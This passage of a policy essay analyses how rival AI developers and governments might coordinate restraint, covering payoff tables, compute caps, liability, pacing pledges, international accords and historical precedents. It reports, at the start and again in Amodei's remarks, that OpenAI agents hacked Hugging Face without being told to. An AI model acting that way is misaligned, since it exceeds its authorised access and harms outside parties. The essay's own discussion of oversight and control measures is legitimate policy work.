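Internal use can also harm outsiders. Mills reports that OpenAI agents running on unreleased models hacked Hugging Face. This contradicts the assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's model that a capability creates no risk until it becomes visible.

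Companies can also give different customers different amounts of access. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. It probably does this because customers want it, since the filters would otherwise interfere with legitimate research.

Some people would apply a broader version of this to the strongest models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes offering access through products for business, science and mathematics without releasing the models' full capabilities. Customers would have something closer to Aguirre's tools, while the developers kept general agents for their own use. Researchers warn that testing and using the models internally would still be risky, and that rivals would find it harder to see how fast each company was moving.

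## What could make restraint hold between rivals

Several heads of AI companies say they would slow down if their rivals did too. One way to achieve this is to persuade the rivals that racing is a mistake. Governments could also make racing less worthwhile, or set rules for every competitor at once.

### Persuading a rival not to race

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a country harms its own interests by racing, even if it would probably win. They begin with the payoffs a supporter of racing might assign to each outcome, then revise them in three steps. Higher payoffs are better for the country making the choice, and only their order is supposed to matter.

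| | Both hold back | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but when both race, each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back.

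The next row lowers the value of a mutual race because its dangers go beyond losing control of an AI. Even if developers learned to make AGI do what they intend, a small group could misuse it, or a frightened rival could start a war to prevent its completion. AI that can locate nuclear submarines could also weaken nuclear deterrence. Racing also leaves less time for safety research, since doubling the pace of development halves the time researchers have with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

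Racing while a rival holds back is less valuable because a lead in AI may not bring military dominance. The leader might need to be many generations ahead, and the rival can narrow the gap by stealing the leading model or sabotaging a data centre.

The bottom row is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. If one side holds back, the other now does best by holding back too, but racing is still the best reply to a rival who races.

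Most of the argument depends on that final revision. One row earlier, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race, even though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in that row. The extra value in the bottom row comes from cooperation that the countries have not yet arranged.

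You also can't tell how much trust a country needs from the order of the outcomes alone. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, then with the numbers in the bottom row, holding back is the better choice when 5*q* > 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so *q* must exceed one-third. If joint restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the order would be the same, but *q* would have to exceed two-thirds.

Suppose one government accepts the bottom row while its rival still believes the top one. The rival races whatever the first government does. The first government then gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races too. For restraint to hold, both governments have to accept the bottom row, and each has to know that the other does.

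Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to respond to a rival who is certain to race, and they consider such certainty unrealistic. They argue that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. In 2025 they did not think an AGI race was under way, since governments were investing relatively little and researchers still moved freely between laboratories and countries. Public statements have since become less reassuring. In September 2026 Donald Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A Chinese official who read that would have little reason to think Washington favoured restraint.

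The rival's opinion would not matter in one case, where a mutual race is so likely to end in extinction that letting the rival win is preferable. A country should then hold back whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of their numbers. This case arises only if the country's own entry into the race adds substantially to the danger, and Tan's model assumes that it does not.

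### Abundance and uncertainty

Drexler thinks AI will change what is at stake between rivals. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that if the world's resources could grow a thousandfold, making sure that growth happened would matter more than getting 90 per cent of the total instead of 50 per cent.

He assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling adds the same amount. Suppose a country now has half the world's resources. It can share a thousandfold expansion equally with its rival, or it can race and take 90 per cent, at some risk of a disaster that leaves it with only what it has today. On these assumptions, it should race only if the risk is below about 8 per cent (1 − ln 1,000/ln 1,800). If the expansion were only tenfold, it could accept a risk of about 20 per cent.

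The size of the expansion matters here only because racing might prevent it. If losing a race only meant getting a smaller share, the gamble would be equally attractive at any size under logarithmic utility. A rival who thinks racing is safe therefore has no more reason to cooperate when the expansion is large than when it is small.

Drexler also argues that nobody can be confident of winning. Governments don't know how fast algorithms will improve, what their rivals have developed in secret, or how a conflict between AI systems would end. This uncertainty is a good reason not to stake a country's survival on winning. But a government that can't tell whether its rival is racing may race as a precaution.

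Drexler accepts that abundance gives rivals a reason to cooperate but doesn't make them secure. He would add "structured transparency", negotiated ways to reveal particular facts while protecting other secrets. For example, inspectors might put filtered questions to a database that nobody could open without several parties' permission. He also expects advanced AI to let rivals build defences quickly and on such a scale that attacking becomes pointless. Those defences would depend on industrial capacity that nobody has yet, so they can't reassure anyone during the years it takes to build that capacity. He suggests that analysts can meanwhile prepare plans for cooperation that leaders may want later, even while official policy is to compete.

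### Threats, caps and liability

A threat can work on a rival who dismisses the dangers of AI, because the rival only has to fear the threat itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called mutual assured AI malfunction. Under it, states would derail one another's attempts to build superintelligence through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

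If data centres became very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could stop each other's projects only with military strikes. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that a forbidden model was being trained there, and start a war between nuclear powers. Attacks on buildings also don't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, so the arrangement could gain time but probably wouldn't last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about whether the arrangement is worth the risk.

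Aguirre would rely on law. His proposals include caps on the computing power developers may use, and legal liability that rises with a system's autonomy, generality and capability.

A cap on computing power is attractive because more capable models have generally needed more of it, and chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Keep the Future Human calls for a government programme to develop security mechanisms on the chips, building on existing export controls. If the cap held, no company would have to match a rival's enormous model, because no rival could build one. Aguirre expects companies would instead spend that money on making smaller systems better and more specialised.

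Liability would work by changing which product is more profitable. Suppose an agent would earn a company £3 million a year more than a tool, but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing £5 billion in harm. The expected harm is £5 million a year. If victims have to prove negligence and succeed in only one case in five, the company expects to pay £1 million a year and chooses the agent. If it must pay for the harm however careful it was, it expects to pay £5 million a year and chooses the tool. Its competitors in the same market would face the same calculation, so it would not lose business by being cautious. But a start-up with only £500 million to lose would expect to pay at most £500,000 a year, so it would still sell the agent unless the law also required it to carry insurance.

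### Recognising an agent

A cap on the computing power used to train models limits their capability but not their autonomy, because a customer can still turn a tool into an agent by adding software. A cap on the computing power used to *run* models would restrict a group as large as OpenAI's 10,000 mathematical agents, but not a single agent with access to a bank account.

Officials can identify an agent more reliably by looking at what happens to its output. In Utah's acne pilot, they only need to know whether a doctor approved the prescription first. Prescriptions, bank payments and share trades already pass through licensed organisations that keep records. A law could therefore make whoever removes the approval step, developer or customer, responsible for the consequences.

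This would not help much where no such checkpoint exists. If a company lets an agent write its code or direct its research, the only record may be the company's own. Even a pharmacy's records can't show whether the doctor read the prescription before approving it.

Publicly releasing a model's parameters creates a further difficulty, because anyone who downloads them can usually remove the model's safeguards and add whatever software they like. If that person stays anonymous, there is nobody to hold responsible. *Keep the Future Human* therefore calls for strong restrictions on which models developers may release openly.

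### The campaign for a common pace

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It noted that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The published page lists 1,171 signatories, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* later reported more than 1,200. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta.

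The statement sets no limits, so there is nothing to verify. Its signatories also disagree about what should follow. One Google employee who signed called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. A more specific report that month, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), recommended a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, which would spread the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

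Amodei made his own proposal in September. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He thought an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

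His plan has three parts:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of verifying it seriously.

Anthropic immediately committed to hosting the evaluators. They would get desks, access badges and company laptops, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (Associated Press, 2026). Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as promising that OpenAI will do the same.

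Embedded evaluators address a weakness that Fudenberg and Koh identify with their model: rivals can't see what a company does with an unreleased AI system. A cap on chips wouldn't reveal this. An evaluator on site can check how staff are using the system and whether a promised delay is really happening. But this information helps rivals only if the evaluators can share it with them, and companies will want to keep their methods secret.

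At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. As a first step, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that the law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic was also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

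Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the fourteen-day wait in Anthropic's voluntary rule hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that AI might go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. In that case, the voluntary rule would add 84 days. The proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, at least close to the extra year or two that Amodei says he wants. Both figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

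The waiting period is still an unusually direct restraint on how a company uses AI internally. While it lasts, it is stricter than a tools-only rule because it bars the new model from advising on capability research as well as from carrying it out. But someone will have to decide what counts as capability research, since work that makes a model more reliable can be described as safety research and also make the model more useful.

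### What companies and governments have signed

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to call all AI "super intelligence", so the accord's title does not refer only to systems far beyond human ability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

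Under the accord, each company is supposed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of its board to receive all the reports. The auditor checks whether the company's own controls work. Because the findings go to that company's board, a competitor learns little from them about whether it can safely slow down. The accord also doesn't limit how capable or autonomous a model may be, or how fast a company may develop it.

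Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei described it as only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Audits would also be useful under a later agreement on speed, because the auditors would already know the companies.

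The Paris Call, signed on 9 November, has the support of more governments but fewer of the leading developers. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

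Developers who signed the Call promised to report their models' known capabilities and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to interrupt them. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. Rivals would learn more from these arrangements than from the White House accord. But the Call sets no limit on capability or speed, and the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

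The United States and China have agreed on less. After a September summit, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control.

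The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. If it became a treaty, it would be a rule about tools and agents in almost exactly Karnofsky's sense, but it would be very hard to verify. An inspector could confirm that a weapon had a button for an officer to press, but not that the officer had the time or information to refuse.

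An incident channel is easier to set up because neither side has to concede anything. It could prevent a government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But it helps only after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't show either country how fast the other is developing AI.

### Choosing what to measure

On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from Pachocki.

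Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. The measure is precise and takes little compute, and people can attempt the same task, so a model's ability can be compared with theirs.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026). He published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

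His last objection is especially serious for anyone who prefers tools, because a perplexity limit might hold back a pure predictor like Bengio's before it held back a dangerous agent. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory that had reached the limit could keep training its model as an agent. Adding software that lets the model act would not change its perplexity score. A better limit would need to include tests of what a system can do when it acts by itself, and those tests cost more and depend on the software around the model.

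Other proposals rely on measuring computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications available. The July 2026 version, by Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, describes thresholds for the number of calculations used in training. Inspectors would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify.

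That ban is necessary because better algorithms make a fixed computing threshold less effective. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a developer could build an equally capable model three years later with an eighth of the computing power. But inspectors would find a better algorithm much harder to detect than a warehouse full of chips. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will doesn't exist.

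### Recombinant DNA and human cloning

Scientists have held back from profitable or prestigious work before. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case they created dangerous microbes. Researchers complied. In February 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them as many of the experiments proved safer than feared.

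This resembles Karnofsky's plan for extending autonomy as evidence accumulates, and it shows that competitive researchers can wait for one another when the delay is short and they have a realistic way to resume. But the biologists were a fairly small community that depended heavily on public grants, so the main funder could enforce the rules, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. Today's AI companies have customers, private investors and products that already take actions.

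Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996, and no birth of a cloned person has been confirmed since. Many countries prohibit cloning people. In Britain, scientists can get a licence to create cloned embryos for research, but putting one into a womb is a crime. The embryo is the same in both cases, and the law forbids the act that changes its role. This is useful for thinking about AI agents because the same model can be used in a tool or an agent.

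Restraint on human cloning is a poor guide to restraint on AI, because cloning a person is harder and brings less reward. Producing a cloned baby would take a clinic, a willing mother and nine months, and would give the country no economic or military advantage. A programmer can turn a language model into an agent in an afternoon and copy it thousands of times, and many companies will pay for the result. Most people also find human cloning repugnant, whereas hundreds of millions already use AI. The cloning example shows only that a ban can hold worldwide when hardly anyone gains by breaking it, and the gains from AI could be enormous.

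### Who would benefit from the rules

Critics worry that rules for everyone would favour some competitors. An annual audit costing £20 million would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company that earns £20 billion, but 40 per cent from one that earns £50 million. A rule that applies only above a certain level of computing power would spare most small companies, though it might discourage them from growing.

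Amodei's plan raises a more specific concern about competition. Associated Press reports that it might require the US government to grant waivers from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Companies would need the waivers because they can hardly agree on a common pace if discussing it is illegal. But an agreement among the current leaders to develop more slowly could also protect them from one another and from newcomers. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. The danger to competition would be smaller if the waiver covered only safety measures, had an expiry date, and required a public official to attend the discussions.

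Restraint can also concentrate power. If rules bar developers from releasing strong models openly, fewer people can study those models or compete with their makers. Aguirre accepts this conflict. His suggestions in Keep the Future Human include AI development by governments and non-profit organisations, a public fund that owns shares in AI companies, and personal assistants with a legal duty to serve their users. None of these would stop a company from keeping its strongest model for itself, and a rule that restricts only what companies sell could encourage that.

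The hardest objection is that restraint favours whoever does not comply. In response, Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips away from China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants stronger protection against the theft and copying of American models, so that China can't overtake the United States during a slowdown. Armstrong's model supports part of this reasoning, since a leader with a wide lead can be careful without being overtaken.

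However, the same policy makes an agreement less attractive to China, which would be promising to slow down while its rival kept better chips and models. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's bottom row, joint restraint is worth 5 and racing alone is worth 3. If accepting a permanent disadvantage cut the value of joint restraint to 2.5 for China, racing would again be its better choice whatever the United States did. American negotiators may therefore have to offer something in return, such as access to safety research or a gradual loosening of the chip controls as inspectors confirm that China is complying. But each concession would also narrow the lead that lets the United States slow down.
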